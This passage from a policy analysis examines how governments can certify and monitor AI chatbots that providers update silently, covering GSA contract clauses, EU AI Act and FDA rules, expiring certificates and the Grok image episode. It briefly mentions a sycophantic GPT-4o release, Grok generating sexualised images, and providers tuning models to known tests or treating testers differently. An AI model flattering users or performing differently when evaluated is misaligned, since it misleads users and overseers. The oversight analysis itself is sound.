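Notice is of limited use to a customer who can't yet test the replacement. Google, for example, has moved an alias to a new model on the day of its release. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) therefore advises buyers to ask for time to test the new model, as well as the old one's retirement date.

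The rules on what customers may do with a model can change too. Abraham and Bucknall point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have one usage policy for the whole service. If that policy changed in June, a ministry using a snapshot it had pinned in January would presumably have to follow the new version.

### Permission to test

A tester may not have clear permission to run its prompts. Six of the nine developers in the study by Abraham and Bucknall have terms that restrict benchmarking or that a company could read that way. Cohere explicitly bars using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which might extend to testing. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have no such terms. Among the hosts, Together AI also prohibits benchmarking.

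Governments are in a somewhat better position than this count suggests. A health ministry doesn't build chatbots, so a clause about competing products shouldn't stop it from testing one, though Cohere's clause would. It is less clear whether a competing-products clause would prevent testing in a country that also funds its own language model.

Companies do enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct rival, so it is hard to infer from this case how Anthropic would treat a ministry.

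Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. It would cover good-faith testing for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set time. Copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law already contain comparable protections.

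Testers should notify the provider after the test, because a provider that knew beforehand could recognise their accounts and treat them differently. A ban on commercial aims might exclude a private laboratory that a ministry pays to do the testing. A rule that protects testers from lawsuits should also protect their accounts, since they can't finish the test if the provider closes an account or, as OpenAI did with some Codex users, moves it to a weaker model.

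### The US government's March draft

A government can also write its right to test into the purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which agencies across the US government buy goods and services. In 2026 it drafted a standard clause for AI, number 552.239-7001. The version that came out in March, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained several terms that bear directly on silent updates:

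- Before withdrawing or replacing a model, the contractor had to make a "reasonable effort" to let the government use the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The contractor had to report any change that materially weakened safeguards, increased bias or made answers less truthful, within seven days of identifying it.
- For systems that work in several steps, the contractor had to supply a summary of those steps, including which model the system had routed a request to and why.
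- The government could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, and the contractor had to provide tools for running them automatically.

These terms would have solved several of the ministry's problems. The ministry could have used the routing record to see which model had answered. The tests would have run on the production system, so the contractor couldn't have offered a specially prepared copy. The government wouldn't have had to reveal its questions, which would have made it harder to train a model on them. The clause also took precedence over the contractor's and provider's own terms, so a ban on benchmarking couldn't have blocked the tests.

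The draft also had weak points. A contractor who made a reasonable effort to arrange the 30 days would have complied even if the effort failed. The draft didn't define major and minor versions, so a company could have halved the testing time by calling every update minor. The parties to an individual order could also have agreed to rewrite the paragraph on model changes, though not the one on the government's benchmarks. An agency in a hurry might have given up its notice period to get a lower price.

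### What survived in June

GSA published a revised draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments before taking further action. Two law firms compared the versions for their clients in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The table draws on their accounts and on the wording that the Coalition quotes.

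| Term | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the successor | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Kept, for a minimum evaluation period, with 30 days' notice of the replacement |
| Notice of planned changes | 30 days, mainly for changes of supplier or in the list of AI systems used | 30 days, for any material change, including one to a model |
| Notice of weaker safeguards or worse answers | Seven days from identifying the change | Kept |
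| Notice of emergency changes | No separate rule | As soon as practicable, with any steps for repair or reversal |
| Record of intermediate steps | Required, including routing decisions | Kept, but the law firms don't mention routing |
| The government's own benchmarks | At any time | Kept |
| Rewriting the change rules for one order | By agreement | Only with written authorisation from the government's contracting officer |

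On balance, the June draft gave the government more warning. The March draft had no general duty to announce a planned change to a model, only a duty to offer access before replacing it. In the June draft, the duty to provide access still depended on "reasonable efforts", as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement notes, but the new 30-day notice and the existing seven-day notice did not.

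GSA evidently had silent updates in mind. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models, where a change could covertly affect outputs or decisions while the contractor stayed the same. A model under domestic control can change in the same way, and most of the changes described so far came from American companies.

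If the June terms had covered the services involved, they would have given customers very different amounts of warning about past changes. Anthropic deliberately loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, so it would probably have had to notify customers within a week. When bugs damaged Claude's answers in August 2025, the seven days would have begun only when Anthropic identified the fault, about a month after the first bug appeared. The seven-day rule would not have covered OpenAI's October 2025 update, which improved ChatGPT's answers to people in distress, because the rule applies only to changes for the worse. Customers would have been told about that update in advance if it counted as material.

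### Objections and the final clause

The companies' most useful objections concerned who can give notice and which changes it should cover. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that a contractor who builds a service on someone else's model can't announce changes it doesn't know about. The June draft let contractors show that they had checked their suppliers by either passing the duties on by contract or obtaining a signed assurance from each supplier. According to the Coalition, the large developers would agree to neither. It asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from what the developer disclosed.

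This would be fairer to the contractor, but a developer that disclosed nothing could then change its model without anyone breaking the contract. The Coalition also suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of those that accepted. That seems a better solution, since it places the duty on the company that makes the change.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objected to the June draft's definition of a material change. The definition included any modification that "could affect" the trustworthiness, security or operational integrity of the contract. Almost any change to software could do that. The Association cites a case where new wording in an error message caused a failure. People and automated tools may make hundreds or thousands of changes to a large system every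 day. The contractor couldn't collect them all, and the contracting officer, who doesn't know how the system works, couldn't judge them.

OpenAI's fingerprint codes raised much the same problem, because customers can't tell which changes matter from a label that changes every day or two. The Association would limit notice to changes "likely" to have an effect, after weighing the importance of the altered part against the risk. But this leaves the decision to the company, which may misjudge the effect, as Anthropic did with its instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers. A contract could avoid much of the argument by requiring notice of any change to certain parts, such as the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules, and applying the Association's test to everything else.

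The Association also worried that its members could lose contracts over secret government benchmarks. It accepted that companies might tailor a model to questions they knew, and asked for a general description of the tests that would stay the same throughout the contract. The ministry could offer this with little risk by telling the provider that it tests advice on doses, infants and emergencies, while keeping the 500 prompts secret.

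Some of the largest companies had other priorities. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics, whose main complaints were the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the clause's "unbiased AI principles". These principles require a model to be truthful and politically neutral, and breaching them carries the heaviest penalty in the June draft. If the government ends a contract because the contractor failed to correct a breach, the contractor must pay reasonable decommissioning costs, up to a limit. An unannounced update doesn't by itself lead to that payment, though the government may suspend a system that performs badly.

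GSA issued the clause around the start of October 2026. The agency adopted it as a "deviation" from its purchasing regulations, which allows officials to use it before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). It keeps the core of the earlier drafts. Zava reports that the clause combines notice of model changes, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer.

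Some earlier critics were relieved, but Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, found that they still had concerns about how the clause would work in practice. After less than seven weeks, it is too early to know whether providers will give useful notice or whether agencies will have anyone available to test a successor model when the notice arrives.

### Freezing a version

A cautious buyer might prefer a stronger promise, that the provider will keep the tested version unchanged until the contract or certificate ends. This would make the certificate easier to interpret, but it could leave people with a worse product. If a ministry had frozen the September 2025 version of ChatGPT for a year, its patients would have gone without OpenAI's October improvements for people in distress until the following autumn. A frozen filter would also remain vulnerable to any bypass discovered later.

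Old versions are expensive to run as well. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits would occupy at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, day and night, even if only one ministry still used it. Commercial models may well be much larger. If 20 countries each froze a different version, the provider would have to maintain 20 services and fix security faults in all of them.

GSA's approach avoids most of this because notice and overlap don't require the provider to freeze a model for long. The old model runs for another month while the customer tests the new one, and then the provider can retire it. Urgent repairs don't have to wait. Under the June draft, OpenAI could have corrected the sycophantic GPT-4o on the same Sunday night and told its customers afterwards. Companies could misuse the emergency rule for routine updates, so a contract should require them to give a reason each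 time and let the customer dispute it.

A month is enough for a fairly serious test. If the ministry sends its 500 prompts twice and a doctor needs two minutes per answer, grading takes about 33 hours. The largest test considered earlier, with 7,800 answers, takes 260 hours, or just over three working weeks for two doctors. Finishing that test in the 15 days that the March draft allowed for minor versions would take at least three doctors working full-time.

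Overlap becomes harder when a provider updates often. At DeepSeek's pace of about one release every two months, a 30-day overlap for each release would have kept the ministry testing for half the year. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it would have had to run two versions for 150 days. A company could instead release fewer, larger updates, which would help testers but make users wait longer for improvements.

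The GSA terms also give the buyer time to evaluate a successor but no right to reject it. If the new model fails, the ministry can withdraw its certificate, or stop using the service if it has an alternative. Zava recommends keeping a fallback ready for this reason. The ministry could also ask the provider to keep the old version available for a few more months if the new one fails a test agreed in advance. This would burden the provider less than a promise to freeze every version, since it would apply only after a failure.

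### The app on patients' phones

None of these terms would automatically cover the chatbot that the ministry certified. Patients use the app under the company's consumer terms, to which the ministry isn't a party. GSA's March draft covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which may differ from the public product. The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. The Association for Competitive Technology thought that ChatGPT might become common enough to be exempt, while small specialised models would still have to comply.

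A government's version of a model can be less cautious than the public's. The March draft barred a system from refusing a government request on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. Pullin and colleagues write that the June draft dropped this rule, but Letson and colleagues, from the other law firm, write that the draft kept it. If US agencies got a version with fewer refusals, their tests wouldn't show how often the public version refuses to explain how to hide an overdose.

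The ministry could try to make it a condition of buying a chatbot for its clinics that the company also gives the same notice of changes to its public app. The US government might get a company to accept this, but a small country probably wouldn't, because the company could lose more by changing its release schedule than by losing the contract. Zava recommends GSA's terms to private buyers but warns them not to expect GSA's bargaining power.

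### Buying together

Small states could gain some of that power by buying jointly. GSA already does this within one country. It negotiates once, and many agencies buy on those terms. Several health ministries could agree on a common clause and offer the provider a single, larger contract. They could also share the testing. If ten ministries divided the 7,800 answers, each would have 26 hours of grading instead of 260. They would first have to agree on what counts as safe advice, which could be difficult where national treatment guidelines differ. Each would also still need to test its own languages.

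A single ministry could make a request that is easier to grant, that the company promise to send it any notice of changes it sends to another government. Once a company has written a notice for US agencies, sending it to Nairobi as well takes almost no extra work. An extra month of access to the old model would cost the company more, particularly if the US agencies use separate servers. The company might worry that a notice about weakened safeguards would help attackers if it became public. It could send such notices to national testers in confidence first and publish them once the safeguards are repaired.

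Without such a promise, information may flow in only one direction. The June draft, as quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, requires 30 days' notice of any change a company plans to make to a model to comply with another country's laws or policies. If a provider planned to alter a model used by US agencies to meet Kenya's rules on medical advice, it would have to tell the agencies 30 days ahead. Kenya would have no matching right to notice of a change made for the US government.

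The simplest arrangement for everyone would be public notice of each model change, with the old and new versions both available to all API customers for the same period. The ministry could then test each new model before the old one was withdrawn, using only ordinary access. For the app, the provider would also have to announce changes to the system prompt and filters, and let testers try the new version before its public release. A provider might agree to this if enough large customers already required most of it. Otherwise, only legislation could extend these rights to people who have no contract to negotiate.

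## Certification rules for products that keep changing

Regulators already deal with products that change after approval. Carmakers send new software to vehicles, and companies retrain the programs that help doctors read scans. The laws on such products differ in what a certificate covers, which may be one version, a range of changes the regulator approved beforehand, or the maker's procedure for releasing updates. Alternatively, a certificate may last only a short time, with checks before it expires.

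### Certifying one version

Certification under the European Union's AI Act mostly applies to one version of a system. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as a safety component of a medical device. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements including accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

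Article 3(23) of the Act defines the term. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, breaks the definition into parts that fit in one line:

substantial = unforeseen **and** (affects compliance **or** changes the intended purpose)

A change is "unforeseen" if the provider did not plan for it in its first assessment, which gives the provider a good deal of control over what counts. In one of CERRE's examples, the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer one, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the vendor needs a new assessment depends partly on whether it had planned for such a swap. A provider can do more work at the start by describing many possible changes, or do less and reassess more often.

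The duty to reassess is in paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, and it applies even if the system stays with the customer who already uses it. But for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. A "new assessment" may therefore be only a check by the company that made the change. According to the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE cites, the manufacturer (here, the provider) also need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect.

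The definition covers changes to a system, not just to a model, so an edit to the system prompt can count. CERRE suggests that official guidance list prompt edits that unlock new capabilities, along with fine-tuning, added tools and reconfigured filters. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system as an example and refers to any change that "may affect" compliance. Read literally, that phrase could cover almost every update, which was also the objection to GSA's definition of a material change. In June 2026 the European Commission was still working on guidelines.

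Updating one AI system can also make another, certified system perform worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores how risky an operation would be, and another monitors patients afterwards and uses that score to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's maker retrains it on newer patients, which improves its accuracy for the elderly. The maker had planned this update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarms were designed around the old scores, so the second system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it and its paperwork is in order.

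These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave a system unchanged, but also to describe their updates as insignificant.

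Even when the rules apply, they will probably not cover the ministry's chatbot. CERRE points out that general-purpose chat systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare a later version with. A chatbot can become high-risk if somebody gives it a high-risk purpose, but whoever does so legally becomes its provider. If a European health ministry turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first, the ministry would have to get it assessed.

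The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. This would give a ministry much of what it usually lacks. However, the European Union lets a provider avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious company could say so in its standard terms.

A provider's own updates can also make a system's purpose unclear. CERRE considers a general assistant that gains the ability to plan, use tools and act inside a company's computer systems. It might begin to do high-risk work, such as comparing job candidates, even though nobody had decided to use it for that. The Act's rule depends on a person having changed the purpose, and in this case it may be that nobody did.

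### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can agree to future changes when it first authorises a medical device. Some changes normally require a new application. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress passed in December 2022, the maker can skip that application if the change is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has accepted.

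FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts for AI devices:

- a description of the specific changes that the maker plans
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

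The plans are optional, and Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require a new submission. The statute requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changed versions and require the maker to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

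Another provision limits gradual drift. Many devices reach the US market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. If a maker has changed the earlier device under a plan, only the version the FDA originally authorised can serve as the predicate. Otherwise each new device could differ slightly from the latest version of the one before it, and after several steps there might be devices on the market that nobody would have accepted as equivalent to the first.

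The ministry could make the same mistake with monthly tests. Suppose it tolerates a fall of up to 2 percentage points from one month to the next. If the pass rate falls by 1 point a month, the chatbot will pass every comparison but lose 6 points in six months. The ministry should compare each new result with January's, not the previous month's.

EU law has a similar exception in Article 43(4) for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, whereas the providers of the large chatbots discussed here trained new versions and chose when to release them. Those providers could still try to rely on the general definition of a substantial change, which exempts changes the provider foresaw.

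A plan protects users only from problems that the tests in its protocol can detect. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o would presumably have passed a protocol made up of the company's usual tests. It is also hard to write a plan for a general-purpose model. The maker of a program that detects skin cancer can specify that it will retrain the program on images from new cameras, but a chatbot's maker retrains it to improve its coding, its manner and its knowledge of history, and any of these changes might alter its medical advice. A plan that allowed "further training" without limits would in effect permit any change.

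A narrower plan that limits the results of the changes could work for the ministry. The provider could retrain the model as it liked, as long as the new version still told users to call an ambulance in every agreed emergency and scored within a fixed margin of the January score on a private set of medical questions. The ministry would have to run the private test itself before release, so it would need early access to the new version.

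### Certifying the maker's process

Car regulators use a different solution. A carmaker may update a car's software for years after selling it, so UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU, Japan and other members of a UN vehicle agreement adopted in 2020, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing updates. Before each update, the maker must determine whether the change could affect anything the authorities have approved, such as the brakes or steering, and record its decision. The certificate for the maker's system lasts at most three years.

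The regulation also provides for a software identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so software relevant to steering has its own identifier under Regulation No. 79. The maker must change the identifier if an update leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port and compare it with the approval documents.

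An RXSWIN, which identifies the software in a vehicle system, is supposed to stay the same through minor updates, and a change to the brakes need not alter the number for steering. This avoids the main fault of OpenAI's fingerprint codes, which varied constantly without showing whether anything important had changed. A chatbot could return numbers of this kind with its answers. The number for medical advice would change after new training or a looser filter on overdose questions, but not after a repair to the tool that draws charts.

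The arrangement depends on the maker's judgement of which updates matter. Anthropic believed that its instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers did no harm, so it would presumably have kept the same number. The provider would also choose which number to send with an answer, and without attestation a tester couldn't check that it matched the system that produced the answer. A car inspector at least has the vehicle and can take its computers apart if there is reason to suspect fraud.

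The AI Act also provides for certifying processes, but only when an outside body takes part in the assessment. That body also examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and changing its products. Under Annex VII, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 7*, the provider must tell the body about any intended change to the approved procedures or to the list of AI systems they cover.

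Inspectors at an AI company could find out things that prompting the model can't reveal, such as who is allowed to edit the system prompt, whether a second person has to approve the edit, and what happens when testers feel uneasy about a version that scores well. One employee could apparently rewrite Grok's instructions in May 2025, and an inspection might have caught that weakness beforehand. The process certificate would show the ministry that the provider handles updates carefully, but good procedures don't guarantee good answers. The ministry still wouldn't know how the current version advises, in Kiswahili, a parent whose infant has a fever.

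A small country probably couldn't inspect an American or Chinese AI company by itself. It could accept another country's inspection, as countries do for cars under the UN agreement, and test the model's answers at home.

### Certificates that expire

A regulator can also limit the damage from unnoticed changes by making certificates expire. Under Article 44 of the AI Act, certificates from outside assessors last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the assessors carry out periodic audits in between. At the rate DeepSeek updated deepseek-chat, a four-year certificate would span about 25 releases.

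The ministry could issue three-month certificates instead. At the average rate in the logprob study, an endpoint has about an 81 percent chance of going three months without a detectable change. If the ministry sends its 500 prompts twice each quarter and doctors spend two minutes on each answer, grading takes about 133 hours a year. The ministry could continue cheap monitoring between tests and repeat the test early if there is an alarm.

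This approach requires the least from the provider. The ministry doesn't have to know what changed, or rely on the provider to report it, because it tests whatever is in service on the day. However, the chatbot may get worse the day after a test. If the ministry notices only at the next quarterly test, and changes are equally likely at any time, the public will have used the worse version for about six weeks on average.

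### What the rules for general-purpose models cover

Different rules apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They can use the EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they have to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They have to update the report if its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold, for instance because further training, new tools or more computing time per answer has materially changed what the model can do. If they make such a change on purpose, they should finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they also have to provide a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

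A new system prompt, filter or router could therefore count, but only if its effect on those risks is large enough. Abraham and Bucknall object that the EU rules use words such as "material" and "substantial" but don't define how much a model's behaviour has to change. The Commission has given one number in separate guidelines for companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough guide, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold makes sense for fine-tuning but misses most other changes. Rewriting a system prompt takes no training, so the threshold would not cover the edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide".

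California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer must give a justification when it materially changes its published safety framework, the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore overstate the law a little when they summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. The framework must also explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the company largely decides whether a new filter or routing rule counts.

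Neither set of rules would help the ministry much. Both focus on very large harms, such as attacks with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI. A chatbot that began recommending the wrong dose of paracetamol would probably not lead to a new report under either.

### When the tested version is never released

Some government institutes test models before release. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the auditor then has to establish that the released system is the one it tested. The two may differ for good reasons. If an auditor finds in March that a model explains how to hide an overdose, the provider should retrain it or add a filter before the launch in April. The auditor's report then describes a version that the public never gets. The more faults the provider fixes after the audit, the less the report applies to the released product.

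To certify the released model, the auditor needs to test again after the last change. It could repeat the questions the first version failed, along with a sample of the others in case the fix caused new problems. Its report could then give the exact name of the final snapshot. This takes a few more days, just when the company is most impatient to launch.

EU law also leaves some uncertainty about such tests. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a product reaches the market, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in "real-world conditions". CERRE says it isn't clear whether the exemption covers private previews, in which a provider lets selected organisations try an updated model early. High-risk systems have a regulated route for real-world tests, but CERRE found no equivalent for general-purpose models. A provider worried about its legal position might therefore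 give outsiders less early access.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty. The last column of the table lists past changes that might have set off each trigger.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider its legal classification | Anthropic's looser biology filter for Fable 5 |
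| Drift | A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of prompts, beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation | Parasail's move to different hardware |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, computing budget per answer or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time | Claude Code's instruction to keep answers short |

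One change can set off several triggers. Loosening the biology filter, for example, changed a component and also changed which questions Fable 5 refused.

The component trigger would be the most useful to a national tester, because it applies even if no one has noticed an effect. Under it, Anthropic would have had to log the new line in Claude Code's prompt soon after April 16, and users who noticed worse results could have looked it up. The list of components leaves out chips and the software that runs the model, where Anthropic's bugs of August 2025 arose. The drift trigger might have caught those bugs if the monitoring had covered the affected servers.

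Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrations and leave the values to regulators. That is a large gap, since much of the argument over GSA's clause was about where to set such a limit. Somebody also has to decide which behaviours matter, because a pharmacist might welcome a fall in refusals that could alarm a child protection agency.

Abraham and Bucknall also acknowledge that a provider could get around their proposal by tuning each new version to the reference tests while letting its other answers change freely. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. They suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders private ones, and accept that this would reduce the problem without removing it. The component trigger is harder to get around this way because it depends on what the provider altered, not on a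 score. A dishonest provider could still leave the change out of the log, but it would be breaking a clear rule, and a single former employee could expose it.

Providers will probably resist, since clear triggers would cost them money, expose them to more audits and make quick updates harder. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aircraft, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules on disclosing changes. But these industries tend to update their products more slowly, and a duty that suits one change a year might overwhelm a company that makes one every week. The lighter duties for drift and components are a sensible way to address this, because only the largest changes would require a full evaluation.

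### Four certificates for one chatbot

Suppose the ministry had issued its January certificate under each of the four approaches, and the provider then made one change a month. In February it moved the alias to a new snapshot. In March it told the app's chatbot to give shorter answers, and in April it loosened the filter on questions about overdoses. In May it moved some traffic to new chips, where a bug garbled a few answers.

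| Change | One version | Changes approved in advance | Certified process | Three months, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | The certificate ends | It continues if the new snapshot passes the agreed test | It continues if the provider assessed and recorded the change | It continues until the April test, unless monitoring raises an alarm |
| Shorter answers | It ends if it covers the system prompt | It continues if the plan allowed the edit and the answers pass | It continues, and the provider decides whether the edit matters | The April test catches any harm, if staff test the app |
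| Looser filter | It ends if it covers the filters | It probably ends, as few plans would allow this | The provider has to report it, if it considers it relevant | The July test catches it, or the April one if the change came first |
| Bug on new chips | It continues, although some answers are worse | It continues, for the same reason | It continues, but inspectors may ask why nobody noticed | The July test catches it only if the bug is still there |

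A one-version certificate is the clearest option but the easiest to invalidate. It would have ended in February, and the ministry would have learned this only if the provider announced the new snapshot. With advance approval, the provider could have kept the certificate through useful changes, but only by giving the ministry early access to each version. Certifying the process would have left most decisions to the provider.

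The bug in May was unintentional, so no rule that relies on the provider to declare changes would have caught it. Only a new test could have caught it, and that would have taken some luck.

If the provider does not help, the ministry should choose the three-month certificate, which it can issue and withdraw on its own. It should test the app as well as the API, because two of the four changes might never have reached the API. If the provider later agrees to announce changes to the prompt and filters, the ministry can repeat the relevant questions immediately and rely less on the next quarterly test. Under an approved plan, a provider that has passed several tests in a row could then keep its certificate for longer.

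### Grok's images

Governments had to judge a changing product under pressure in the winter of 2025–26. In late December, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Users of X were also asking it to undress women in ordinary photographs. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. The European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem.

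The three Asian countries restored access to Grok within a few weeks. Indonesia's communications ministry did so after X sent it a letter listing steps to improve the service and prevent misuse, and the ministry warned that it could block Grok again if it found further violations. That was a reasonable way to end a temporary ban, but a letter is weak evidence of a fix. It describes what the company has done or intends to do, so the company can change the filters again the following month without making the letter untrue.

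Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which one the company later released as the fix. The fault might also have been in a filter or in the image feature on X, in which case knowing the exact model version would not have explained it. A regulator that wanted to confirm the fix therefore had no fixed versions from before and after it to compare. It could only ask for such images again and see whether Grok refused.

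The EU later adopted a ban that doesn't depend on versions. Since December 2, 2026, a provider may not offer an AI system for making child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A regulator can apply the ban to whichever version is in service at the time. The safeguards the EU lists include training the model to refuse, careful prompt design, filters and limits on use. A provider that removed a filter could therefore break the law without changing the model's weights.

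Testing compliance with the ban is awkward because a tester who gets a chatbot to produce child abuse images has also produced them. The regulation makes an exception for tests of a system's compliance, but only where national law provides a defence. A national tester would need to settle this with prosecutors before testing begins.

The EU also strengthened the AI Office, which now supervises chatbots built on a company's own general-purpose model and AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions. The office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it, and preserve any data and documents needed for an investigation. If it had issued such an order in the first days of the scandal, investigators could have looked for the old filters, prompts and model versions before the company replaced them.

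The AI Office can also make a company's promises legally binding, and reopen the case if the company breaks them or the relevant facts materially change. Binding promises would have been a stronger basis for restoring Grok than a letter. The company could have promised to keep certain filters in place and to report any change to them. The regulator could have repeated its private test each month and compared the results with those from the day it lifted the ban.
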